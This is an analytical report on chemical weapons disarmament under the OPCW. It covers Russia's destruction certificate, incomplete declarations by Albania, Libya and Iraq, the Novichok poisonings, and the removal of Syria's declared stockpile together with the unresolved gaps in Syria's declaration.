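On 27 September 2017, Putin gave the order by video link, and workers at Kizner destroyed the last shell. The same day, OPCW Director-General Ahmet Üzümcü announced that Russia had destroyed all 39,967 tonnes of the chemical weapons it "possessed" (OPCW, 2017). *Marking a Milestone* (OPCW, 2017) reports that two weeks later he gave a Russian deputy minister a certificate for the same quantity.

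Describing the destroyed weapons as those Russia "possessed" could suggest that it had no others. In *Ceremony marking the closure of Kizner Chemical Weapons Destruction Facility*, Rao (2017) more accurately referred to the stockpiles "declared by the Russian Federation". The inspectors had verified destruction only at the seven plants where Russia brought its declared weapons.

The plants had also produced a great deal of toxic waste. Sanders-Zakre reported that Russia's industry minister, Denis Manturov, said at the ceremony that Russia would treat it later at Kambarka, Gorny and Shchuchye. All three sites had left the OPCW's verification regime by 2016. If Russia had kept to the compromise, it had already destroyed their reaction masses under supervision, and only less sensitive waste remained. Üzümcü did not mention the waste in his statement, although the OPCW addressed the issue of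 waste when the United States finished in 2023.

The certificate also did not establish whether Russia's declaration was complete. The U.S. Department of State concluded in 2011 that it was not, and Russia had never declared the nerve agents known as Novichok.

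## Late and disputed declarations in Albania, Libya, Iraq and Russia

Like Russia's, the declarations by Albania, Libya and Iraq had gaps. Albania and Libya both turned out to have chemical weapons that they had not declared, and Iraq declared a stock that nobody could safely count.

### Albania's depot

Albania was a member of the Convention when it took effect in April 1997, so it should have declared any chemical weapons within 30 days. According to NTI, the government only told the Technical Secretariat in November 2002 that it had discovered a stockpile, apparently acquired under Enver Hoxha, the communist dictator who died in 1985.

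Albania's stock totalled 16,678 kg, according to the Tirana Times (2007), and included mustard, lewisite and small amounts of other arsenic compounds. IWPR's *Field of Deadly Chemicals Alarms Albanians* describes about 600 canisters at a site roughly 40 kilometres from the capital. Officials found the depot while looking for small arms that the old regime had hidden around the country, according to StrategyPage's *NBC Weapons* (2004).

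Boyd reports in *Albania Has Chemical Arms; CWC Review Conference Meets* that Albania quietly told the other members it had chemical weapons in mid-March 2003, around the time the United States invaded Iraq to look for such weapons. Albania could not afford to destroy its stock, so the United States agreed to pay. The OPCW (2007) reports that its Director-General visited Albania in September 2007 and commended it for being the first possessor state to finish destroying its stockpile. Treating a late declaration this leniently encourages other governments to come forward, but it also means that a state loses little by waiting to declare.

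Probably not everyone in the Albanian government had forgotten the weapons. Foreign news reports mentioned chemical weapons in Albania in April 1997, and the next year an Albanian prosecutor said that former officials had authorised the use of lethal gas. The government may have known about the depot all along and declared it when the attacks of September 2001 made Western countries keen to help destroy such stocks.

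Another country's declaration might have exposed the depot sooner. Arms Control Wonk (2013), a specialist blog, says China supplied the chemicals. If the shipments exceeded the Convention's threshold for declaring past transfers, China should have listed them, and the Secretariat could have asked Albania what had happened to the chemicals. Declarations are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether China left the shipments out, the shipments were below the threshold, or China listed them and nobody followed up.

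### Libya's hidden munitions

Libya joined the Convention in January 2004, shortly after its ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, promised to give up his weapons programmes. It declared 24.7 tonnes of sulfur mustard, 1,390 tonnes of precursors, 3,563 unfilled bombs and three production plants, according to IDSA's *2011 Libyan Disclosures*. The US State Department helped Libya prepare the declaration quickly and accurately, according to NTI.

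All the mustard Libya declared was in bulk containers. OPCW inspectors verified it and visited Libya regularly for the next seven years. Throughout that time Libya also had undeclared mustard, some of it loaded into artillery shells and aircraft bombs.

After rebels overthrew Qaddafi in 2011, the new authorities announced the discovery of the hidden weapons on 1 November and formally declared them on 28 November. Inspectors arrived in January 2012 to check the new declaration, according to the OPCW (2012). At Libya's request, they also examined other munitions, mainly artillery shells, and concluded that these were chemical weapons Libya also had to declare.

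By then all the newly declared items were at Ruwagha, the desert depot that held the declared stock. IDSA cites reports that the new authorities had found them at two undeclared sites, so inspectors had probably not overlooked them during earlier visits to the depot.

The additions brought Libya's total to 26.3 tonnes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Finishes Destroying Mustard Agent*. The original declaration had therefore left out about 1.6 tonnes, or 6 per cent of the mustard, including all the mustard loaded in munitions. The declared mustard was in containers and the declared bombs were empty, so the hidden shells and bombs were the weapons Libya could have used soonest.

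When inspectors returned in November 2011, they found that nobody had diverted any of the declared mustard during the war. Their account of the declared stock was accurate, as in the example of the 500 shells in a shed.

Libya destroyed the last of its mustard munitions on 26 January 2014, with German, Canadian and American help, according to the OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Category 1 Chemical Weapons* (2014).

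### Removing Libya's precursors

In February 2016 Libya asked for help with its remaining precursors. According to the OPCW, security was getting worse, the storage tanks were in poor condition, and officials feared that terrorists might obtain the chemicals. The Convention normally requires a state to destroy its weapons at home, but Syria's stock had already gone abroad for destruction. The Arms Control Association's *Last CW Materials Removed from Libya* describes this as the precedent for Libya.

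The Executive Council backed the removal on 20 July, and the UN Security Council endorsed it two days later. A Danish-led operation shipped some 500 tonnes of chemicals out of Libya in August, and they reached Germany on 8 September. A state-owned plant at Munster finished destroying them on 23 November 2017. The OPCW's Director-General announced in January 2018 that Libya had destroyed its whole declared stockpile.

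Guterres (2018), in *Letter dated 1 February 2018 from the Secretary-General*, forwarded the Director-General's closing account to the Security Council. It gives 1,181 tonnes of precursors, and the separate entries add up to that:

| What Libya or Germany destroyed | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Sodium sulfide and sodium fluoride, 2005 | 551 |
| Isopropanol, diluted in 2016 | 114 |
| Pinacolyl alcohol, used to make soman, burned near Tripoli | 19 |
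| Four chemicals shipped to Germany | 496 |
| **Total** | **about 1,180** |

But Libya had declared 1,390 tonnes in 2004, and the closing account does not explain the 209-tonne difference. Some of the chemicals may have leaked or evaporated from the failing tanks, or Libya may have corrected its original figure.

### Iraq's sealed bunkers

Iraq joined the Convention in 2009. That March it declared the remnants of chemical weapons in two bunkers at Muthanna, including the bombed one where the sarin rockets had been sealed in at UNSCOM's direction. Conditions inside were too dangerous for Iraq to make a detailed inventory, according to an OPCW text reprinted in Iraq Business News' *Iraq congratulated on Complete Destruction of Chemical Weapons*.

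Libya had concealed weapons, whereas Iraq reported where its weapons were but admitted that it could not count them. Inspectors in Iraq therefore had no list to compare with what was there.

The lack of an inventory mattered more after Islamic State captured Muthanna in 2014. Nobody knows whether the group took any chemical weapons or precursors, according to Kurdistan 24's *Iraq's chemical weapons fully destroyed, 30 years after Halabja*. With an inventory, inspectors could have checked what was missing once the Iraqi government had retaken the site.

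Iraq began destroying the remnants in 2017, reportedly by encasing them in concrete, which spared workers from handling leaking rockets that were probably useless by then. Diplomat Magazine's *Iraq completed Destruction of Chemical Weapons Remnants* (2018) says the OPCW announced on 13 March 2018 that the work was complete. Rudaw's *Iraq welcomes certification it has destroyed all chemical weapons* reports that the Director-General gave an Iraqi minister a certificate recognising the complete destruction. The OPCW thus accepted that the weapons were beyond use, although nobody had established how many there were.

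### Novichok agents and the Salisbury poisoning

The main concerns about compliance with the Convention involve Syria and Russia, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*. The concerns about Russia centre on the Novichok agents, nerve agents that Soviet chemists began developing in secret in the 1970s. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked at the state institute responsible, revealed the programme in a Moscow newspaper in 1992, and the authorities arrested him. Russia did not mention any Novichok agent in its 1998 declaration to the OPCW.

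The treaty covered Novichok agents even though its schedules did not list them at the time, because its definition of a chemical weapon is not limited to listed chemicals. Article III also requires members to declare laboratories and test sites that they have used since 1946 mainly to develop chemical weapons. Russia should have declared any Novichok agent it still had when it joined. Even if it had none, it should probably have declared the places where its chemists had developed the agents.

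On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok agent. At the British government's request, OPCW staff collected their own samples and sent them to designated laboratories. In April the OPCW confirmed the identification and reported that the chemical was very pure.

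High purity suggests a skilled laboratory but does not show which one. The OPCW did not name the country that made the agent or the people who used it. Britain blamed Russia based on other evidence, including intelligence. The US government (2018) certified that the attack put Russia in breach of the Convention.

Dawn Sturgess, who lived near Salisbury, died that July after handling a perfume bottle that contained the agent. Rampling, Britain's ambassador to the OPCW, reported in *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* that a British inquiry had concluded in December 2025 that Russia was responsible for her death.

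### The new entries in Schedule 1

In November 2019 the Convention's members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the first change they had made to its lists of chemicals. They adopted two proposals, one from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and the other from Russia. The change took effect in June 2020.

Using these agents as weapons was already illegal, but listing them also brought them under the treaty's strictest routine controls. A member may make Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical attack, and may never hold more than one tonne of them in total for these purposes.

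The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia on 20 August 2020, and doctors in Berlin later treated him. At Germany's request, OPCW staff took samples of his blood and urine. Designated laboratories found traces of a nerve agent that resembled the new entries in Schedule 1 but was not on the list. Because a chemist can slightly alter a listed agent to produce an unlisted one, the Convention's broad definition matters more than its lists.

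The laboratories identified the poison in both cases but not who used it, so FDD (2026), from an American policy institute, goes too far in stating that the OPCW confirmed Russia's use of banned agents. The OPCW's members have given it a standing mandate to identify perpetrators only in Syria, as Director-General Fernando Arias explained in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

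Russia has denied poisoning either man. In 2018 its officials also denied that Russia had ever had a programme called Novichok, and suggested that Britain or another Western country could have made the agent. The Czech Republic (2026) told the Executive Council that Russia had still not given a credible explanation of the 2020 poisoning.

Navalny survived that attack but died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a poison first found in a South American frog. The finding comes from their own investigations, not the OPCW's. Arias told them that the Convention covers any toxic chemical used to kill people, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he had no reason to question the finding, according to Straight Arrow News'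 *Rubio says US aware of reports Russia poisoned opposition leader*.

### A stockpile, a bottle or a laboratory

The poisonings do not show that Russia kept an undeclared stockpile. A small perfume bottle holds only a few grams of agent, and no material balance could have revealed so little, because even an error of one part in a million in Russia's declared 39,967 tonnes would be 40 kg.

The agent used in Salisbury could have been left over from Soviet times or made much later. If the Russian state still held it in 1998, Russia's declaration was false. If a Russian laboratory made it in, say, 2017 for use as a weapon, Russia broke the ban on production, but its declaration of stocks could still have been correct when it was submitted.

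Russia may also have kept the ability to make such poisons. *Russia's Normalization of Chemical Weapons Use as a Future International Challenge*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, reports that one Russian state institute makes both Novichok agents and epibatidine. If so, a working laboratory explains the poisonings better than a hidden depot, because chemists who can make a few grams on request do not need to store tonnes. Chemists still know how to make an agent after inspectors have had the production plant demolished.

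### American findings and Russian counter-charges

The United States assesses that Russia maintains an undeclared chemical weapons programme, according to FDD. A programme can consist of research and production without a large stockpile. In its April 2025 compliance report, the US State Department (2025) left compliance with the Convention to a separate report, but noted that in 2024 the United States had sanctioned three Russian government bodies that it linked to chemical and biological weapons programmes, as well as four companies that supported them.

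In July 2025 the United States (2025) told the Executive Council that Russia was clearly violating the Convention by using chemical munitions in Ukraine, including some with chloropicrin. Armies used chloropicrin as a choking agent in the First World War, and farmers now use it to fumigate soil. Because an army can obtain it without a secret Cold War stock, its use would breach the Convention but would be weak evidence about whether Russia's 1998 declaration was complete. Arias reported in March 2026 that the OPCW's three visits to Ukraine had confirmed a different chemical, CS, a tear gas that police may use but armies may not use in war.

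Russia rejects the accusations and has made its own against Ukraine and its backers. In July 2026 its ambassador to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, denied that Russia was unwilling to cooperate and said it gave all its explanations on time, according to RIA Novosti's *Постпред при ОЗХО опроверг утверждения о неготовности России сотрудничать* (2026). Aleshin's *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия* (2026) reports that Tarabrin also accused Ukraine of using chloropicrin munitions in the Donetsk region on 6 January and 17 April. In November he accused Ukraine's backers of sending it chemical military supplies, according to RIA Novosti's *Спонсоры Киева поставляют ему химоружие, заявил постпред России при ОЗХО* (2026).

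Russia asked the OPCW in July 2025 for a technical visit of its own, and the two were still discussing legal and technical details eight months later. In November 2026 Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council. It received 46 votes and lost to Poland and Estonia, according to UNN's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026). The vote probably reflects members' views of the war as much as of the chemical evidence.

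### How the gaps came to light

| State | What was missing | How it came to light | Time since the declaration was due or made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | the whole stock, about 17 tonnes | the government reported it | over 5 years |
| Libya | 1.6 tonnes of mustard, some in munitions | a new government reported it | nearly 8 years |
| Iraq | a count of the weapons | Iraq said so in its declaration | none |
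| Russia | any mention of Novichok agents | a chemist described them in 1992, and the Salisbury attack showed that somebody still had one | 20 years, to the attack |

Inspection alone found none of these four gaps. Inspectors confirmed the Libyan discovery and OPCW laboratories identified the poison in Salisbury, but in both cases someone else had told them where to look.

Albania had reason to correct its own record because it had no use for the weapons and could expect help destroying them. A government that wants to keep its weapons has no such reason to come forward. Qaddafi's successors completed Libya's declaration because they had no interest in protecting his secrets, but other countries could not have counted on a revolution. An attack can expose a weapon that its owner hasn't admitted having, but only after people have been hurt, and it does not reveal how much more there is.

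These four cases do not show how often declarations are incomplete, because any gap that nobody has discovered is missing from the table.

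## Removing Syria's declared stock, 2013 to 2014

Syria gave up its declared chemical weapons during a civil war, under threat of American air strikes, on a nine-month timetable. It had about 1,300 tonnes to destroy, far less than Russia or the United States. According to its declaration, none of it was inside munitions.

### Ghouta and the threat of air strikes

In August 2013 a United Nations team was in Damascus to investigate earlier reports of chemical attacks. Early on 21 August, rockets hit several suburbs in the Ghouta area of the city. The team reached the suburbs five days later, under a local ceasefire that applied for five hours a day. A sniper fired on its convoy on the first day. Over three visits, the team had seven and a half hours in the suburbs.

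The team took 30 samples in and around the impact sites, and blood, urine and hair from 34 survivors. Laboratories found sarin or related chemicals in most of the samples from the ground and the rockets, and signs of exposure in almost all the survivors. The United Nations (2013) called this "clear and convincing evidence" that the rockets had contained sarin. Cooling air kept the gas close to the ground that night, and many people were sheltering on the lower floors of buildings. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, the US government said that 1,400 people had died, more than 400 of them children. UN News' *UN Security Council agrees to rid Syria of chemical weapons* (2013) gives the number of civilians killed only as "hundreds".

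The team did not say who had fired the rockets. The American and French governments blamed the Syrian government and prepared air strikes, while Syria blamed the rebels. On 9 September US Secretary of State John Kerry told a journalist that Syria could avert the strikes by handing over all its chemical weapons within a week, but added that it wasn't going to. Within hours the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, proposed that Syria give them up. Syria, which had until recently denied having any, welcomed the idea. On 14 September the United States and Russia agreed on a plan in Geneva, and Syria submitted the documents to join the Convention.

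The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Joint Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) argued that the weapons had become a liability for President Bashar al-Assad, who could avoid strikes only by giving them up verifiably. This gave him a good reason to cooperate with inspectors, but he could also have avoided strikes by giving up most of the weapons and hiding the rest, as long as nobody found out.

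### The decisions of 27 September

The Geneva plan, *Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (OPCW, 2013), set a target of eliminating all the weapons and equipment in the first half of 2014. The two governments had agreed on an estimate of what Syria held and thought the best way to control it was to remove as much as possible from the country.

The Executive Council made the target binding on 27 September. Its decision, the OPCW's *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), gave Syria a week to supply details of its stock, 30 days to submit a formal declaration, and until 1 November to destroy its production and filling equipment. It also gave inspectors an "immediate and unfettered right" to inspect any site in Syria. If another member named a suspicious site, inspectors were to go there as soon as possible, unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted or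 consultations had settled the matter. At least on paper, this power was much stronger than a challenge inspection, which could involve a wait of up to five days.

The same evening, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2118, which made the decision binding on Syria. The United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2013) gives the full text. The resolution entitled inspectors to visit places and interview people. It also authorised other countries to acquire and transport the weapons, which the Convention otherwise forbids, and to destroy them.

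Kerry and Lavrov disagreed about what would happen if Syria cheated. According to the resolution, the Security Council would then impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and military force. Kerry emphasised this threat, while Lavrov stressed that the resolution was not adopted under Chapter VII and did not allow coercion. Any measures would have needed another vote, and Russia could have vetoed them.

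### What Syria declared

Syria submitted its declaration in late October, a few days early. *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2013), the first of the OPCW's monthly reports on the operation, lists about 1,000 tonnes of Category 1 chemicals, 290 tonnes of Category 2 chemicals and 1,230 unfilled munitions. Syria declared 41 facilities at 23 sites: 18 production plants, 12 storage facilities, eight mobile filling units and three others. The OPCW also counted the mobile units as production plants, bringing the number of plants to 26. Syria also reported two cylinders that it said belonged to someone else, and inspectors later confirmed that they contained sarin.

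Equipo Nizkor's *All Syrian Category 1 chemicals destroyed* (2014) gives the OPCW's later figures as about 1,040 tonnes in Category 1 and 260 in Category 2. *Syria's CW declaration*, a post on the specialist blog The Trench, notes that the declared stock was a third larger than outsiders had assumed. Their estimate had been too low, so they could not use it to rule out a still larger stock, even though declaring more than expected may look honest.

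Most of the Category 1 chemicals were components of binary weapons, which form the agent by mixing two chemicals shortly before use. The components are much less poisonous than the agent. The largest item was 581.5 tonnes of DF, a sarin precursor. Syria also had about 20 tonnes of ready-to-use mustard.

These chemicals were much easier to remove than filled munitions would have been. Unlike the workers who dealt with the sarin rockets at Blue Grass, those in Syria had no explosives to handle and could pack the chemicals straight into shipping containers. The empty munitions never had to leave Syria. A ship could carry the treatment equipment because it only had to process bulk liquids, which the US military had designed it to do, according to DVIDS, an American military news service. A plant that could also take shells and rockets apart would have been far larger.

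### Inspection in a war zone

The inspectors started with the production equipment, because without it Syria would have struggled to turn its precursors into weapons. Nineteen OPCW staff arrived on 1 October. Syria only had to make the equipment unusable by the first deadline and could demolish the plants later. By 22 October it had disabled the equipment at 20 of the 26 plants. It finished on 31 October, a day early, according to The Peninsula's *Syria chemical arms facilities destroyed* (2013).

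On 16 October the OPCW and the United Nations set up a Joint Mission, led by the UN diplomat Sigrid Kaag. The OPCW provided the inspectors, and the UN provided security, transport and medical care. The United Nations' *Letter dated 28 October 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013) reports 26 OPCW experts and 50 UN staff. Syria remained responsible for the destruction, so the mission's staff did not carry it out themselves. Syria gave them a long list of equipment it said it needed for the work, and the UN refused to supply any item that an army at war could also use.

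By 27 October the inspectors had visited 21 of the 23 sites, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *OPCW completes first round of verification activities in Syria* (2013). The other two were too dangerous to visit. Syrian staff filmed one of them, near Aleppo, with sealed cameras, following the inspectors' instructions. The cameras had GPS, according to PRI (2013), so the inspectors could confirm where the staff had filmed. The footage showed a building with extensive battle damage that had long been out of use, as Syria had declared, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *Mission Update* (2013).

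The footage was good evidence that the declared building was derelict. The GPS data made it hard for the Syrian staff to film a different place, but they still carried the cameras, whereas an inspector on the spot could have noticed something unexpected and gone to look at it.

### The timetable for removal

Syria told the OPCW's Executive Council that it could not destroy its chemicals at home in time. On 15 November the Council adopted *Detailed Requirements for the Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), under which most of the stock would go abroad. Syria would own the chemicals until they were destroyed, but would lose control of them once they left the country. Syria also said it could not pay for destruction abroad, so the OPCW set up a trust fund, which had received about €50 million by July 2014.

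The Council also shortened the usual preparation time. It asked to receive the verification plan for each destruction plant abroad 30 days before the plant started work. Under the ordinary rules, the Secretariat drafts such a plan at least 270 days ahead.

Syria and its helpers met the first main deadline and missed most of the rest:

| Task | Deadline | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Disable production equipment | 1 November 2013 | 31 October 2013 |
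| Ship out the mustard and main binary components | 31 December 2013 | by 23 June 2014 |
| Ship out the other chemicals | 5 February 2014 | by 23 June 2014 |
| Destroy the isopropanol in Syria | 1 March 2014 | by July 2014 |
| Destroy mustard residue in old containers | 1 March 2014 | by 24 April 2014 |
| Destroy the production plants | 15 March 2014 | 12 still standing in August 2014 |
| Destroy the mustard and main binary components abroad | 31 March 2014 | August 2014 |
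| Destroy the other chemicals abroad | 30 June 2014 | January 2016 |

### By road to Latakia

Syrian forces guarded the convoys that took the chemicals to the port of Latakia. Before each convoy left, Joint Mission staff checked the chemicals against the declaration, listed what went into every shipping container, took random samples and sealed the containers. At the port they checked the lists and seals, and the contents of some containers, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 25 April 2014 from the Secretary-General* (2014).

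In late March 2014 Syria stopped the convoys for two weeks. It said fighting north of Latakia had forced it to divert the troops protecting them. The OPCW's Director-General attributed this explanation to the Syrian government without saying whether he accepted it. The fighting was real, but the inspectors depended on that government for their security and could not easily judge how much of the delay was necessary.

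Syria had promised to clear all but two of its sites by 13 April and the last two by 27 April. By 24 April, after 18 convoys, 92.5 per cent of the declared chemicals had been removed from the country or destroyed. The rest were at one site near Damascus that the government said it could not clear safely. The last shipment left Syria on 23 June.

### Hydrolysis aboard the Cape Ray

A Danish cargo ship, the Ark Futura, took the DF and the mustard to the Italian port of Gioia Tauro. There, on 2 July, crews transferred them to the Cape Ray, an American government ship, which then sailed into international waters. It began destroying them on 9 July with four OPCW inspectors on board, according to the OPCW's July 2014 report. (A Pentagon spokesman had already announced the start two days earlier, in the U.S. Army's *Cape Ray teams begin neutralizing Syrian chemicals* (2014).)

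The ship carried two treatment units in a sealed tent. Each cost about $5 million and had a titanium-lined reactor, where the crew neutralised the chemicals with water and other reagents (hydrolysis). A unit could treat about 490 litres of mustard in two hours, according to the U.S. Army's *Army team to destroy Syrian chemical weapons afloat*. The crew tested batches in a portable laboratory to confirm that the agent was gone, according to the Army's *Army Marks 10-Year Anniversary of Syrian Chemical Agent Destruction*.

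The crew finished destroying the 581.5 tonnes of DF and 19.8 tonnes of mustard on 18 August, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Ship Neutralizes Syrian Chemical Arms* (2014). They averaged about 15 tonnes a day, well below the two units' combined maximum of 50. The US defence agency in charge said that nobody had destroyed chemical weapons aboard a ship on the open sea before, according to Marine Link's *MV Cape Ray Signals DTRA 'Mission Complete'* (2014). The US Army had sunk its last shipload of sarin rockets off Florida on 18 August 1970. The Cape Ray's crew pumped all the liquid waste into tanks and took it to Finland and Germany for further treatment.

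The OPCW counted the DF and mustard as destroyed while this waste was still at sea. The United States had long opposed giving Russia the same credit before it had treated its reaction mass. For Syria, the Council had avoided that dispute in November by setting a deadline for "effective destruction" and postponing the decision on a date for the reaction mass.

### Destruction on land

Syria destroyed 133 tonnes of isopropanol within the country. Subtracting that and the Cape Ray's cargo from the declared stock leaves about 570 tonnes, which went to commercial plants in Finland, the United States and Britain. Ekokem, a Finnish waste company, handled some of it at Riihimäki, and a high-temperature incinerator at Ellesmere Port in England burned another part.

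The Norwegian ship Taiko was supposed to carry all the hydrogen fluoride and hydrochloric acid to the American plant, but because of the delays in Syria, some chemicals left the country too late for it. The British government offered to have those chemicals destroyed in Britain instead.

According to the OPCW's August 2014 report, all the Category 1 chemicals and 65 per cent of the Category 2 chemicals had been destroyed by 22 August, making up 93 per cent of the total. Destroying the rest took until January 2016.

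### The 27 production plants

Syria destroyed its eight mobile units in December 2013. By late April 2014 the Joint Mission had also verified the destruction of five of the 18 fixed plants. Twelve of the others included aircraft hangars or underground structures. American, Russian and Syrian officials met in Moscow to work out the details of how Syria should destroy these twelve, and the Executive Council agreed on a plan on 24 July, four months after the deadline. The plan included extra monitoring of the sites, and the OPCW consulted the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, about suitable equipment.

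That July, Syria declared a 27th plant, where it had made ricin, a poison from castor beans. It said it had disposed of all the ricin before the Convention took effect for Syria in October 2013. The plant was in territory the government no longer controlled, which made both statements hard to check. All 27 plants are among the 97 worldwide that OPCW members had destroyed or converted by the end of 2023.

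### Verified destruction, assumed completeness

By July 2014 the inspectors had good evidence that every chemical Syria had declared had left the country or been destroyed there. They had checked the stock in storage, sealed it, checked it again at the port and sent colleagues to meet the ships. By January 2016 they had verified that all the declared chemicals had been destroyed.

Planners had to assume that Syria's declaration was complete. In October 2013 the inspectors reported that what they had seen at 37 facilities matched what Syria had told them, which supported the declaration's correctness. In principle they could go anywhere else in the country, but they needed a reason to choose a place and a safe way to reach it.

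Syria amended its declaration in March, April and July 2014, and the Executive Council was already urging it to help answer the Secretariat's questions about what was missing from it. Many of those questions were still open when Assad fell in December 2024. OPCW teams visited 19 locations in the following year, only four of which Syria had declared, according to Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026).

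## The gaps in Syria's declaration, 2014 to 2024

In April 2014, while convoys were still taking Syria's declared chemicals to Latakia, the OPCW's Director-General set up a team to check the declaration for omissions. Over the next ten years, the team found some undeclared equipment but no hidden stockpile. The Technical Secretariat still concluded that the declaration was wrong, because Syria's statements contradicted laboratory results, its own records and one another.

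### The Declaration Assessment Team

The Declaration Assessment Team, made up of specialists from the Secretariat's staff, had to cover four decades of work at dozens of places. By its 25th visit to Syria, it had interviewed more than 70 people, collected over 160 samples and obtained more than 100 documents, according to the OPCW's *Declaration Assessment Team*.

As in Iraq, samples from soil or equipment could show which agent had been at a site, but rarely how much or when. The team also needed documents and witnesses to draw up a material balance like UNSCOM's.

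Syria produced few original documents and kept the team away from the programme's senior leaders. Syrian officers also told witnesses to change their statements halfway through interviews, according to three sources in Reuters' *How Syria continued to gas its people as the world looked on* (2017). In the spring of 2015 inspectors waited in their car for about an hour outside a warehouse near Damascus that turned out to be empty. They suspected that somebody had cleared it out while they waited, but they could not prove it.

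Syria originally declared four agents and added a fifth after talking to the team. Samples then pointed to five more. Syria admitted researching one of these, but by July 2016 it had not adequately explained the other four, according to the OPCW's *Conclusions on the Outcome of Consultations with the Syrian Arab Republic* (2016).

### The unfinished plant at al-Sayed

Al-Sayed was an underground site about 25 miles west of Homs. Syria said it had planned to mix sarin there and load it into munitions, but had never completed the project. The team's soil samples contained traces of sarin's main ingredients.

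The journalist Colum Lynch obtained a confidential report by the team and described Syria's explanations in *Foreign Policy*. *'Outstanding issues' fuel suspicion that Syria is hiding chemical weapons* (2020), an article on al-bab, a website about the Arab world, summarises them. Syrian officials first said that sanctions had forced them to install used equipment from other plants, which was presumably contaminated. They also suggested that lorries moving equipment out of the rebels' reach had carried traces in on their tyres. Finally, they said that a secret experiment ten years earlier to combine sarin and VX in one warhead had failed and caused a large spill.

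The inspectors found none of these explanations scientifically plausible, and Syria had no original documents about the experiment. The last explanation also undermined Syria's earlier account, because a large spill of nerve agent at al-Sayed would mean that more than unfinished building work had taken place there.

The OPCW's public reports describe a similar dispute over an unnamed plant. Syria had declared that it never used this plant to make chemical agents or load them into weapons. After reviewing samples and other evidence, the Secretariat concluded that the plant had been used to make nerve agents, load them into weapons, or both. In October 2020 it asked Syria to declare the types and quantities of these agents. The OPCW (2021) repeated the demand in September 2021. *Letter dated 30 June 2022 from the Secretary-General* (Guterres, 2022) reports that the Secretariat was still waiting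 that month.

The Secretariat kept asking for quantities because Syria could have made ten kilograms of nerve agent there or ten tonnes.

### Agent and bombs said to have been used up

Syria's records showed that it had made more of some chemicals than it had declared. In 2014 and 2015 it told inspectors that it had used 15 tonnes of nerve agent and 70 tonnes of sulfur mustard for research. That amount of mustard is more than three times what the Cape Ray's crew destroyed.

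Reuters reported that inspectors did not find these amounts credible, because research needs only a fraction as much. An army that fired a shell containing 5 kg of nerve agent every working day would take about 12 years to use up 15 tonnes. Field tests over four decades could have consumed a lot, and Syria told the team that its tests had used large quantities of precursors and munitions, but it could not document enough of this. In its public conclusions of 2016, the Secretariat was more cautious than Reuters' sources, stating only that it could not verify how much Syria had used or destroyed before joining the Convention.

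Syria gave a similar account of at least 2,000 empty aircraft bombs designed for chemical agents, saying it had converted them into conventional bombs and then used or destroyed them. The inspectors doubted this because the conversion would hardly have been worth the effort and expense. Ahmet Üzümcü, the OPCW's Director-General, told Reuters that his staff had not seen a single example.

Scrap metal might have supported Syria's version. Syria had agreed to keep the remains of some destroyed munitions and production equipment for further study, but on one visit the inspectors found them gone. A military official later said that he had sent them to a local smelter, which left the inspectors with the same problem as UNSCOM's with Iraq's ingots. (In May 2026 OPCW staff found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in Syria, as the OPCW reported that month.)

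### Six unexpected compounds

The last big dispute before Assad fell concerned samples that the team took at two declared sites in September 2020 and April 2023. The results pointed to undeclared work on several agents. The OPCW reported in July 2024 that, for two of these agents, the results pointed to the full cycle from research to production, testing and storage.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, had already told the Security Council in 2021 that inspectors had found an undeclared agent in large storage containers at a declared site, according to Rudaw's *Watchdog reports undeclared ‘chemical warfare agent’ at Syrian site*. She said this might imply undeclared production. Laboratory research would not normally need such large containers.

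Syria's ambassador to the OPCW replied that the laboratories had found six compounds, none of which Syria had intended to make. According to Atieh (2024), in *Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Program*, side reactions had produced them in very low concentrations as impurities in the main product. The ambassador also objected that the Secretariat was opening new issues while experts were still discussing the results.

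Side reactions leave impurities like these alongside a main product, so the explanation works only if Syria had declared making that product at that site, by a process that yields those impurities. The Secretariat had asked for an explanation it could verify, and judged the reply insufficient. In September 2024 Syria finally handed over original production logs from one of its former plants, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2024).

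### Twenty amendments and 26 issues

The Secretariat recorded each major discrepancy as an "outstanding issue" and closed the issue once Syria resolved it. The January 2022 count comes from Global Issues' *UN disarmament chief urges Syria to come clean on chemical weapons* (2022), the June 2024 count from a United Nations record of a Security Council meeting, and the last count from the OPCW.

| Date | Amendments to the declaration | Issues opened | Resolved | Still open |
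|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 17 | 24 | 4 | 20 |
| June 2024 | not given | 24 | 7 | 17 |
| September 2024 | 20 | 26 | 7 | 19 |

Through amendments and other admissions, Syria acknowledged another production plant, four more research facilities, several thousand munitions and significant amounts of agent. Its first declaration had therefore been incomplete by its own account, and it remained unclear whether the amended version was complete.

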